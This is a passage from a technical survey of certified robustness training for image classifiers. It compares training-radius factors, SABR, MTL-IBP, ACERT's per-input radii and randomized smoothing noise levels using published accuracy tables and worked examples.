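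Kaulen and colleagues estimated the factor's importance and found it influential for SABR on every benchmark, for MTL-IBP on many, and for IBP at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. They add that larger factors give stronger certified accuracy in the two IBP cases. But of the three IBP configurations they list for Tiny ImageNet, the one with the largest factor has the lowest certified accuracy. Both can be true if the statement describes an average over many trials. In the configuration with a factor of 1.403, the certified loss has a final weight of only 0.07, about half that of the other two, so the larger radius may just be compensating for the low weight.

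### When the extra radius costs too much

A larger factor is worth its price only if the gain in certified accuracy matters more than the loss of clean accuracy. Suppose a share p of the inputs in use will carry the worst possible perturbation and the rest none. The network's guaranteed accuracy is then

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × certified accuracy.

If a larger factor lowers clean accuracy by a and raises certified accuracy by b, it pays off when p is greater than a/(a + b). Pairs of neighbouring configurations on the fronts give a rough idea of a and b:

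| Method and test radius | Change of factor | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pays off if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, 2/255 | 1.144 to 1.547 | −1.1 | +4.1 | 22% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 1 to 1.467 | −5.9 | +2.5 | 70% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 1 to 1.102 | −3.2 | +1.0 | 76% |

These pairs are the closest to a controlled comparison, since the main trade-off setting of each method hardly changes within them. They are still not fully controlled. In the SABR pair, for instance, the learning rate drops to about an eighth. But the difference between the radii is large and makes sense. At 8/255 the network has already lost the features it can easily do without, and any further increase in radius removes some that it needs to classify many images.

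Adding the two accuracies together, as De Palma and colleagues did when tuning MTL-IBP, implicitly sets p to 50%. Training at the larger radius raises that sum in the first row and lowers it in the other two.

Sometimes the choice of radius doesn't depend on p. If training at the larger radius pushes clean accuracy below the certified accuracy that a smaller radius already achieves, the larger radius gives both lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy, as it did for COAP on MNIST. The larger radius also has little overfitting to correct if certified accuracy at the test radius is about the same on training images as on new ones.

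### Choosing the factor on held-out images

The extra radius is meant to protect against the difference between training images and new ones, so the factor should be chosen using images that were not used in training. Those images should not come from the final test set. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set in their main experiments, to match earlier work, and then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images as a validation set. At 2/255, every front from the second search was worse than its counterpart from the first. This might be partly because setting images aside can leave fewer for training.

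A workable procedure for a fixed test radius is as follows:

1. Set aside a validation set, train at a factor of 1, and compare certified accuracy at the test radius on the training and validation images. If the two are close, stop there.
2. Otherwise, train at a few larger factors, such as 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5. For each one, retune the setting that most directly controls the trade-off, such as κ for IBP, because its best value depends on the factor.
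3. Certify the validation images at the test radius for every network, whatever its training radius, and choose by the combination of clean and certified accuracy that the application needs.
4. Use the test set once, for the chosen network.

A fast verifier is good enough for step 3 in some cases but misleading in others. Kaulen and colleagues compared how CROWN and a complete verifier ranked the configurations on each front. The rankings were identical for IBP at 8/255, but their rank correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the choice there requires complete verification.

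Small differences in certified accuracy should not determine the choice of factor. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained configurations with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached half a percentage point. On the MTL-IBP front at 2/255, networks trained with factors of 1.174 and 1.168 have certified accuracies of 64.54% and 64.61%. The 0.07-point gap is far too small to justify choosing the second network, whose clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower.

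## Smaller boxes and mixed losses as substitutes for a change of radius

Some of the most accurate certified networks come from methods that keep the training radius unchanged and reduce IBP's influence on the loss. SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the perturbation ball, and MTL-IBP applies it to the whole ball but gives the resulting loss a low weight. Like the radius, the box size and the weight trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, but they don't have the same effect on the network.

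### Propagating a smaller box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. Its main setting is a fraction τ between 0 and 1. With training radius r, it computes the loss on an image x in four steps:

1. Search the ball of radius r around x for a point with a high loss, using an eight-step gradient attack from a random start.
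2. Where necessary, move that point back towards x until it differs from x by at most (1 − τ)r in every coordinate.
3. Put a box of half-width τr around the new point. The box now fits inside the ball.
4. Propagate the box with IBP and compute the cross-entropy on the worst-case logits.

At τ = 1, step 2 moves the point back to x, the box fills the ball, and the method is plain IBP. As τ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the attacked image and the method becomes adversarial training. For τ between 0 and 1, the loss bounds the worst case only inside the box. A point elsewhere in the ball may have a higher loss, so a low SABR loss does not guarantee a low loss across the whole ball.

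With a training radius of 8/255 and τ = 0.1, the box has a half-width of 0.8/255. If the attack raises a pixel value by the full 8/255, step 2 reduces the increase to 7.2/255, and the box covers increases from 6.4/255 to 8/255. If the attack raises another value by 3/255, the box covers increases from 2.2/255 to 3.8/255. The box has a tenth of the ball's width in each of the 3,072 coordinates, so it contains 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume.

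The test doesn't get any easier. A verifier must still prove that the prediction holds throughout the ball of radius 8/255, and since training has done little to tighten IBP's bounds on that ball, the proof needs a stronger verifier such as branch and bound. (The value 0.1 is only an illustration here. Müller and colleagues used 0.7 at 8/255 and 0.1 at 2/255, which give half-widths of 5.6/255 and 0.2/255.)

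### Mixing two losses

MTL-IBP keeps the full box and mixes losses instead. De Palma and colleagues define it as

L = α · (IBP loss at radius r) + (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image).

Training with the mixed loss is adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. The loss on the attacked image is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and the IBP loss is an upper bound, so the mixed loss can be above or below the true value.

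The older loss of Gowal and colleagues has the same form, with the clean image in place of the attacked one. Its weight 1 − κ corresponds to α. At κ = 0 it is also IBP, but at κ = 1 it is ordinary training, which makes no attempt at robustness. (The letters vary between papers. De Palma and colleagues write κ for the weight on the certified loss, and Mao and colleagues write τ for the weight that is called α here.)

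In the two-input network from the first section, the correct class leads by 0.5 on the clean input and by 0.1 on the worst input within radius 0.1, which is (0.6, 0.3). IBP's lower bound on the lead at this radius is −0.1. SABR with τ = 0.1 propagates a box of half-width 0.01 around (0.59, 0.31) and gets a bound of 0.08. For any τ, its bound is 0.1 − 0.2τ.

| τ, α or 1 − κ | SABR loss | MTL-IBP loss | Clean loss mixed with IBP loss |
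|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.501 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

Plain IBP at a radius of 0.07 also gives a loss of 0.654, so on this input SABR with τ = 0.1 seems equivalent to cutting the radius by 30%. But the two losses favour different networks, because IBP at 0.07 leaves out all points further than 0.07 from the input, while SABR still covers points at the edge of the ball of radius 0.1.

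The difference is clearest for a linear classifier, where IBP is exact. If the attack finds the worst point, the worst-case score in SABR's box is y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁ for every τ, the same as at the full radius, and MTL-IBP's loss doesn't depend on α. Reducing r does change which weights are best. The settings τ and α therefore control how much loose bounds add to the loss, while the radius also controls how robust the network has to be. Raising κ reduces both the penalty for loose bounds and the pressure to be robust.

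### A small box compared with a small radius

Müller and colleagues tested this distinction in a deep network. They trained on CIFAR-10 for a test radius of 2/255 with τ = 0.05 and varied the position of the box. A small box centred on the clean image is the same as plain IBP at a training radius of 0.1/255. The results are for the first 1,000 test images.

| Centre of the box | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 2/255 |
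|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Attacked image, box may stick out of the ball | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Attacked image, one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Random point in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Clean image | 82.5% | 27.4% |

Centering the box on the attacked image instead of the clean one more than doubles certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only two points. Reducing the training radius to the size of the box is therefore a poor substitute for SABR, because the smaller box is still centered on the clean image.

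Replacing the attacked image with the clean one in MTL-IBP has a similar effect. At 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 63.24% to 36.09%, even though De Palma and colleagues raised α from 0.004 to 0.01 to make the network easier to verify. Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points. At 8/255, where the IBP loss has half the weight, certified accuracy fell only from 35.44% to 33.62%, and clean accuracy rose from 53.35% to 55.62%. The clean loss can thus replace the adversarial loss when the IBP loss has enough weight to make the network robust by itself.

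Mao and colleagues found that some implementations of the mixed loss used different batch normalization statistics for the clean and robust terms, so the two terms were computed on slightly different networks. They corrected this by using the current batch's statistics for everything, including the attack. Results from older code for intermediate values of κ may therefore be worse than the method can achieve.

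### Why clean accuracy rises

Each weight in a network widens IBP's bounds in proportion to the size of the input box. SABR uses a box of size τr, so training can keep weights that would widen the bounds too much under plain IBP. Shrinking the box often narrows the bounds more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove that when a layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they are in trained networks, the average width after a ReLU grows faster than the width before it.

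Suppose a quarter of the units have intervals centred at 1 and the rest have intervals centred at −1. With a half-width of 4, every interval includes zero, and the average half-width after the ReLU is 1.75. With a half-width of 0.4, the units centred at −1 output exactly zero, and the average is 0.1. Shrinking the box tenfold therefore makes the output 17.5 times narrower on average, and the effect compounds over the layers.

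Measurements on CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255 agree with this. On clean images, 26.2% of units were active after IBP training, 35.9% after SABR and 36.5% after adversarial training. The SABR loss also conflicts less with the clean loss than the IBP loss does. The cosine similarity between each loss's gradient and the clean loss's gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP.

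### Why small test radii benefit most

Training that puts less weight on tight bounds makes a network harder to verify, so the gain in accuracy is useful only if a verifier can make up for the looser bounds. Branch and bound has to split unstable ReLUs, and a small ball leaves fewer of them. In the same networks at 2/255, IBP's bounds left 1.2% of ReLUs unstable after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. SABR therefore leaves about three times as many unstable ReLUs as IBP training, but still few enough for a complete verifier to handle.

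Müller and colleagues varied τ from 0.0125 to 1. At τ = 1, all verifiers gave almost the same certified accuracy. As τ fell, certified accuracy under IBP dropped quickly. Under branch and bound, it first rose, because the networks were more accurate, and then fell once the bounds became too loose.

There is much less room for loose bounds at 8/255 than at 2/255. Two earlier methods, COLT and IBP-R, combine attacks with milder pressure on the bounds. Their certified accuracy was within three points of SABR's at 2/255, but at 8/255 both were below 28%, compared with 35.13% for SABR. MTL-IBP also gains far more from branch and bound at 2/255 than at 8/255. The published settings reflect this difference, as the next table shows with the settings from the original papers and the ranges across the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list from their search.

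| Dataset and test radius | τ, Müller and colleagues | τ, Kaulen and colleagues | α, De Palma and colleagues | α, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | – | 0.01 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.08 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.012–0.029 | 0.004 | 0.001–0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.305–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.216–0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

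The values of τ used at small radii are now much smaller than in the original SABR paper. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues retrained SABR with τ = 0.01 instead of 0.4 and an ℓ1 penalty fifty times larger. Clean accuracy rose from 28.85% to 38.68% and certified accuracy from 20.46% to 25.85%. Since both improved so much, the older settings were poor.

The search also limited the newer ranges, because it allowed only values from 0.001 to 0.5 for both settings. Several chosen values are at one of these limits, and the original τ of 0.7 at 8/255 is above the upper one.

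### The radii of the box, the attack and the test

In the original version of SABR, the attack searches a ball with the same radius as the test. Later work often uses a larger one. The attack radius can therefore differ from both the test radius and the half-width of the box that IBP propagates. For a test radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, published networks used these combinations:

| Method and source | Attack radius | Half-width of IBP box | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
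|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, Müller and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.2/255 | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| SABR, De Palma and colleagues | 4.2/255 | 0.04/255 | 79.69% | 63.33% |
| SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | 5.7/255 or 8.8/255 | 0.04/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues | 4.2/255 | 2/255 | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 4.6/255 or 5.3/255 | 2.3/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% |

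The rows from Kaulen and colleagues show the middle configuration they list for each method. The attack factor ranges from 1.9 to 2.9 across their six SABR and MTL-IBP configurations at this radius. The table gives two attack radii because the paper does not specify whether this factor multiplies the test radius or the training radius, which is larger.

A larger attack radius makes the adversarial part of the loss harder to minimize without widening the IBP box. De Palma and colleagues used one at 2/255 to give the attack more influence on the loss. Müller and colleagues had earlier multiplied the outputs of unstable ReLUs by 0.8 during propagation for the same purpose, which narrows the boxes further. A larger attack radius probably also makes verification easier. A network that withstands attacks at 4.2/255 should have a large margin at 2/255, so even fairly loose bounds can be enough to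 prove robustness.

At 8/255, the evidence for a larger attack radius is mixed. The attack factor is exactly 1 in all three MTL-IBP configurations from the search, but ranges from 1.3 to 2.7 in the SABR configurations. A network at 8/255 is already weak against attacks at the test radius, so a harder attack may lower clean accuracy too much.

The larger attack radius is also relevant to a disagreement about why SABR works. Müller and colleagues argue that a small box around an attacked image gives a better estimate of the worst-case loss than either an attack or IBP. On a small MNIST network, where they could compute the exact worst case, SABR's estimates for 100 images were closer to it on average. But De Palma and colleagues got slightly better results than the original ones with an attack radius of 4.2/255 and a tiny box, which may lie entirely outside the test ball.

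They also measured how closely the training losses matched a worst-case loss estimated by branch and bound. The closest match did not generally give the network with the lowest sum of clean and worst-case loss. At 8/255, for example, the closest match for SABR was at τ = 0.7, with 51.95% clean and 35.01% certified accuracy, while τ = 0.4 had the lowest sum and gave 57.23% and 33.47%. The network at τ = 0.7 still has the higher certified accuracy, so knowing which loss best matches the worst-case loss is not enough to choose between these trade-offs.

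### Changing one setting or all of them

The simplest way to explore the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy is to vary only the mixing weight, α. Kaulen and colleagues did this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, using 20 values of α spaced logarithmically from 0.000001 to 1 and taking all other settings from De Palma and colleagues. They compared this sweep with their joint search, which also varied the training radius, the attack radius, the learning rate and other settings. The joint search was competitive with the sweep at 8/255 and found some better combinations of clean and certified accuracy at 2/255.

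The comparison probably favors the joint search at 2/255. To save computation, Kaulen and colleagues measured certified accuracy with CROWN, which the search also mainly used to choose its configurations. De Palma and colleagues had chosen their settings for branch and bound, which certifies many more images at this radius. But the sweep started from settings that experts had tuned by hand, and it would probably have done worse from an arbitrary starting point. It needed 20 training runs per radius, compared with 300 for the joint search, so it is a sensible first step when good settings are available.

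Changing the radius and changing the mixing weight lead to similar trade-offs at 8/255 but not at 2/255. In the joint search at 8/255, plain IBP with a tuned κ and training radius reached 56.87% clean and 32.83% certified accuracy, close to MTL-IBP's 58.82% and 32.55%. At 2/255, no IBP configuration on the front exceeded 56% certified accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP both passed 64% with higher clean accuracy. The search did not allow training radii below the test radius, so it does not show how plain IBP trained at a smaller radius, such as 1/255, would perform at 2/255 under branch and bound. The centred-box experiment covers only a much smaller radius.

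Even where α and the training radius both work as controls, one may lower clean accuracy less than the other for the same gain in certified accuracy, but the search results at 8/255 don't establish which. Two of the listed MTL-IBP configurations have the same training radius and differ mainly in α. Raising α from 0.216 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 points and raises certified accuracy by 2.2. The third configuration has a training radius a tenth larger and almost the same α, and it gains less certified accuracy for the clean accuracy it loses. But it also uses a different optimizer, more attack steps and a different schedule, so the radius may not be the reason.

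Raising the weight α above 0.5 may gain little. The search only covered values up to 0.5, but De Palma and colleagues report results for CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the logit differences instead of the losses. Raising its α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

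## Giving each training input its own radius

A single training radius can be too large for images near a class boundary, which the network may never certify at that radius, and too small for images far from any boundary, whose loss is already close to zero. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) propose ACERT, which trains each image at the largest radius IBP can currently certify for it. They aim to make networks more robust at a given, fairly high clean accuracy, whereas most work in the field aims for high certified accuracy at a fixed test radius.

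### The certified radius as a root

The certified margin R(r) of an image is the highest upper bound on any wrong logit minus the lower bound on the correct one, with both bounds computed by IBP at radius r. It is the worst-case lead with its sign reversed, so a negative margin means IBP certifies the image. R is continuous, and it never falls as r grows because a larger input box gives wider bounds at every layer.

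ACERT also needs a cap, the largest radius it will assign. If R(0) is zero or more, the network misclassifies the image or has a tie, and the certified radius is zero. If R is still negative at the cap, the certified radius is the cap. Otherwise the certified radius is the root of R, the point between zero and the cap where R crosses zero.

ACERT finds the root with BrentQ, a standard algorithm that keeps the root between two radii, estimates its position by interpolation and halves the interval when an estimate is poor. The two-input network from the first section gives an example, with a cap of 0.3 and the input (0.4, 0.5), which belongs to class A. The second hidden unit stays at zero up to radius 0.05, so R(r) is −0.7 + 2r up to there and −0.9 + 6r beyond it.

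| Step | Radius tried | Certified margin | Source of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.7 | lower end |
| Start | 0.3 | 0.9 | upper end |
| 1 | 0.1313 | −0.1125 | straight line through the two ends |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.0215 | curve through all three points |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | straight line through the last two points |

The certified radius is 0.15, compared with 0.083 for the input (0.5, 0.4). A shared training radius of 0.1 would be too large for (0.5, 0.4) and needlessly small for the other input. On real networks, BrentQ usually finds the radius to within about a millionth in two to four iterations, and it can process a batch of images in parallel.

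### Training at that radius

Training should enlarge the certified radius, but the radius is the output of a search, so its gradient is not directly available. The implicit function theorem supplies it. Write E for the certified radius and θ for the weights. Since R stays at zero when θ and E change together,

∂E/∂θ = −(∂R/∂θ) / (∂R/∂r), evaluated at r = E.

The denominator is positive wherever the margin is rising, so any small weight change that lowers the margin at E also raises E. In the example, the slope at the root is 6. Lowering the constant in B's logit from 0.2 to 0.14 reduces the margin at radius 0.15 by 0.06, which moves the root out by 0.06/6 = 0.01, to 0.16.

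A training step therefore finds each image's radius without computing gradients, propagates a box of that size, and minimizes the cross-entropy on the worst-case logits. As in IBP training, κ weights an additional clean loss.

This changes how much each image influences training. A misclassified image gets a box of zero width, so its certified loss equals the ordinary loss, even at κ = 0. For an image whose radius is between zero and the cap, the correct class exactly ties with its strongest rival. With two classes, the loss is then ln 2 (about 0.69), and training pushes the margin down equally strongly at a radius of 1/255 and at 7/255.

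Lowering the margin is equivalent to raising the radius for each image taken separately, but not for the average over images. ACERT doesn't divide each gradient by the slope of the margin, so images with steep margins, which tend to have small certified radii, count for more than they would if training directly maximized the average radius.

Nurlanov and colleagues set the cap at 0.4 on MNIST, 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. ACERT still needs to ramp up this cap, even though certified radii start small and grow as the network improves. The cap grows from zero over the first 20 epochs on MNIST and the first 80 on the other datasets. Without the ramp-up, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.21% to 52.65%. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that images with large certified radii constrain the network too strongly early in training.

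The baseline, their reimplementation of FAST-IBP, fell further without its ramp-up, from 48.94% to 33.44%. With a clean-loss weight of 0.8, it fell only from 62.84% to 52.10%, about as much as ACERT. Much of ACERT's stability may therefore come from the ordinary loss on misclassified images.

### Results on three datasets

Nurlanov and colleagues trained the same architecture with both methods and varied κ to trace the trade-off between clean accuracy and average certified radius (ACR). They divided the ACR by the cap, so 100% would mean every test image reaches the cap. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT has a normalized ACR of 18%, or about 1.6/255, while the baseline has 9%. At 38% clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, ACERT has 14% and the baseline has 7%.

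Most of the advantage disappears at lower clean accuracy, as the next table shows. Its last column gives certified accuracy at radius 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Method | κ | Clean accuracy | Normalized ACR | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FAST-IBP | 0 | 97.61% | 94.69% | 93.13% |
| MNIST | ACERT | 0 | 98.42% | 95.01% | 93.20% |
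| CIFAR-10 | FAST-IBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% | 34.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | FAST-IBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% | 23.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% | 26.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% | 24.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FAST-IBP | 0 | 25.08% | 21.06% | 17.29% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FAST-IBP | 0.85 | 30.67% | 19.90% | 11.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ACERT | 0 | 32.66% | 21.38% | 12.42% |

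At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, ACERT's accuracy-radius curve starts 13 points above the baseline's and is 8 points below it at 8/255. Nurlanov and colleagues list as a limitation that ACERT has higher certified accuracy at small radii but lower at the large radii most papers report. When κ is set so that the baseline has about the same clean accuracy as ACERT, ACERT is ahead by 2.9 points at 8/255 and by 1.1 points of normalized ACR. These figures come from each method's best single runs, and ACERT's ACR varies by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs.

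The doubled ACR at 75% clean accuracy depends on a weak baseline. Nurlanov and colleagues varied κ for FAST-IBP but kept its training radius at 8.8/255, although a smaller radius is the obvious way to raise clean accuracy. An IBP network from the search by Kaulen and colleagues, trained at 2.5/255, has a clean accuracy of 75.26% and a certified accuracy of 54.29% at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is at least as high at smaller radii, so radii up to 2/255 contribute at least 54.29% × 2/8.8 = 12.3% to its normalized ACR, and larger radii add to this. Using one smaller training radius for all inputs therefore achieves at least a third of ACERT's gain over the baseline, and possibly all of it.

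In the same search, an IBP network with 62.20% clean accuracy reached 28.33% certified accuracy at 8/255, compared with 26.61% for ACERT. Kaulen and colleagues used a complete verifier, which favours their networks somewhat, but the comparison still casts doubt on whether individual radii are better than one well-chosen radius.

A simplified version of ACERT skips the search, assigns radius zero to misclassified images and gives all others the cap. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, this raised clean accuracy from the baseline's 48.94% to 54.35% and normalized ACR from 41.23% to 42.37%, with no extra computation. Adding two iterations of the BrentQ search raised clean accuracy to 61.82% but lowered normalized ACR to 41.66%. Searching for exact radii therefore mainly shifted the balance towards clean accuracy. It also made each training step take about 3.3 times as long, though the total running time,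 which includes validation, rose only from 6.1 to 7.2 hours.

### Combining accuracy and radius in one score

To rank networks along these trade-offs, Nurlanov and colleagues propose the accuracy-robustness tradeoff (ART) score:

ART = √(clean accuracy × normalized ACR).

The score is the geometric mean of the accuracy-radius curve's height at zero and its average height up to the cap, so a flat curve's score equals its height. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores only 0.14% despite 91.84% clean accuracy. But among networks with some robustness, the score favours curves that start high and fall steeply. A curve that falls in a straight line from 80% to zero at the cap has an average height of 40% and scores 57%. A flat curve at 50% scores only 50%, even though its average is higher and it certifies half the images at the cap.

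ACERT produces the favoured kind of curve. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, it scores 50.96%, compared with 44.91% for the baseline. Nearly all of the difference comes from clean accuracy.

Nurlanov and colleagues chose the geometric mean because multiplying every radius by a constant doesn't change the ranking. Lowering the cap can change it, because that removes the right-hand end of every curve. A flat curve at 60% scores 60%, and the falling curve scores 57%. With half the cap, the falling curve's average accuracy is 60% and its score is 69%, so it ranks above the flat curve. Any faults of the ACR also affect the score, and Sun and colleagues criticize the ACR as a metric.

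### Why interval bounds handicap SABR

Nurlanov and colleagues certified every network with IBP alone, reasoning that all the methods use IBP bounds in training. However, SABR uses these bounds only on its small box, and Müller and colleagues designed it for a stronger verifier. Under IBP, the published SABR networks have normalized ACRs of 87.27% on MNIST, 42.45% on CIFAR-10 and 19.99% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is still higher than either ACERT network's, though SABR's clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

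On Tiny ImageNet, the choice of verifier could reverse the ranking of ACERT and SABR. The original SABR network has 28.85% clean accuracy and, under complete verification, 20.46% certified accuracy at 1/255. Its accuracy-radius curve lies between these values, so its normalized ACR is at least 20.46% and would be about 24.7% if the curve were straight. ACERT's best normalized ACR is 21.38%.

The contrast is greater with the SABR network that De Palma and colleagues retrained. By the same reasoning, its normalized ACR is at least 25.85%, whereas ACERT's is 14% at about the same clean accuracy. A complete verifier would raise ACERT's figure too, but would have to nearly double it to close the gap.

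### Earlier work with individual radii

Adversarial training already used individual radii. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, start with a few epochs at a shared radius and then adjust each image's radius once per epoch. The radius grows by one step if the network withstands an attack at a slightly larger radius, and shrinks by one step if an attack succeeds even at the current radius. On CIFAR-10 this raised a network's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% and lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255 by only 1.2 points.

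Their ImageNet results show the same kind of crossing as ACERT's. The next table gives accuracy under attacks that target a randomly chosen wrong class, which are easier to withstand than attacks that can target any class.

| Training radius | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 for every image | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Adapted to each image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

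Balaji and colleagues argue that a shared radius of 8/255 is infeasible on CIFAR-10 because the balls around images of different classes overlap. But the balls around the training images don't meet until the radius reaches about 27/255, so the argument holds only if unseen images of different classes lie much closer together. An image may also be assigned a small radius just because it is difficult for the current network to classify.

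The method of Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) in *MMA Training* is closer to ACERT. For each correctly classified image, they search along the direction of an attack for the point where the prediction changes, then train on that point. They use the same gradient argument as ACERT, but the attack may miss a closer misclassified point and so overestimate the true margin, whereas ACERT's certified radius can only underestimate it.

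Ding and colleagues also explain that individual radii can help difficult images, because training at a fixed radius beyond an image's margin only raises an upper bound on that margin, and the margin itself may not grow. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with Euclidean perturbations, 37.8% of 500 training images still had margins below 0.05 after training at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% with their method.

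An earlier certified training method, from *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019), computes linear bounds over a perturbation ball of the same radius around every image. When these bounds fail to certify the whole ball, they can still certify a smaller one around the image, and the method adds a penalty to the loss to enlarge that smaller ball. ACERT instead recomputes the bounds at each image's own radius, where they are tighter.

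*Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) varies the radius by pairs of classes. A network might have to distinguish dogs from cars at a large radius, but dogs from cats only at a small one. Its guarantee at the large radius is weaker, since a perturbation of that size may still change the prediction from dog to cat.

ACERT seems to have had little direct influence on later interval-based training. Its developers published a conference version with public code in 2024, but newer methods such as the one in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still use the usual fixed radii. One possible reason is that most researchers, including Mao and colleagues, rank methods by certified accuracy at those radii, where ACERT at κ = 0 does worse than its baseline on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Per-input settings have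 been more popular in randomized smoothing, where *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) choose the noise level for each input.

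## Noise level and margin in smoothed and Lipschitz-bounded classifiers

With interval-trained networks, a complete verifier checks one radius at a time, so tracing an accuracy-radius curve takes a lot of computation. Two other families of classifiers give a certified radius for every input, so one pass over the test set yields the entire curve. In randomized smoothing, the amount of noise largely determines the curve. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the logits can change, and the loss function's margin or temperature has much of the same effect as a training radius. Both families certify robustness to Euclidean perturbations, so the radii here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

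### Voting over noisy copies

A smoothed classifier starts from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and predicts the class that the base classifier chooses most often. If the winning class has probability p under this noise, the prediction cannot change within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the Gaussian model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all that is known about the base classifier.

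In the proof, the worst-case base classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance r towards that boundary lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Doubling σ doubles the radius only if p stays the same, and more noise usually lowers p. An image with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.58. At σ = 0.5, it needs a p of at least 0.88 to keep that radius. If p falls to 0.8, the radius shrinks to 0.42, and if p falls below one half, there is no certificate.

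Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, and that the certified radius formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary at any noise level σ. This fits the Gaussian model, where one linear classifier was best at every Euclidean radius. In practice, the trade-off comes from curved decision boundaries and from training the base classifier on noisy images.

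### The ceiling at 3.8σ

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the likely winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

Even if all n copies receive the same class, the bound on p is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so no image can have a certified radius above about 3.81σ, however robust the classifier is.

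Sampling more copies raises this ceiling very slowly, from 3.20σ with 10,000 copies to 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the 10,000 test images, so using a million copies per image would take more than two weeks. Raising σ gives larger radii with much less computation, but it changes the classifier.

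### Curves that cross

Cohen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier at each of four noise levels and certified each at the noise level used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy at each radius.

| σ | Ceiling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | **83%** | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | **61%** | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
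| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | **43%** | **32%** | **22%** | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | **22%** | **17%** | **14%** |

As with the training radius, a higher noise level lowers clean accuracy and extends the curve to larger radii. The curves for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 cross just below radius 0.5, well before either reaches its maximum certifiable radius, so the crossing reflects a real difference between the two classifiers.

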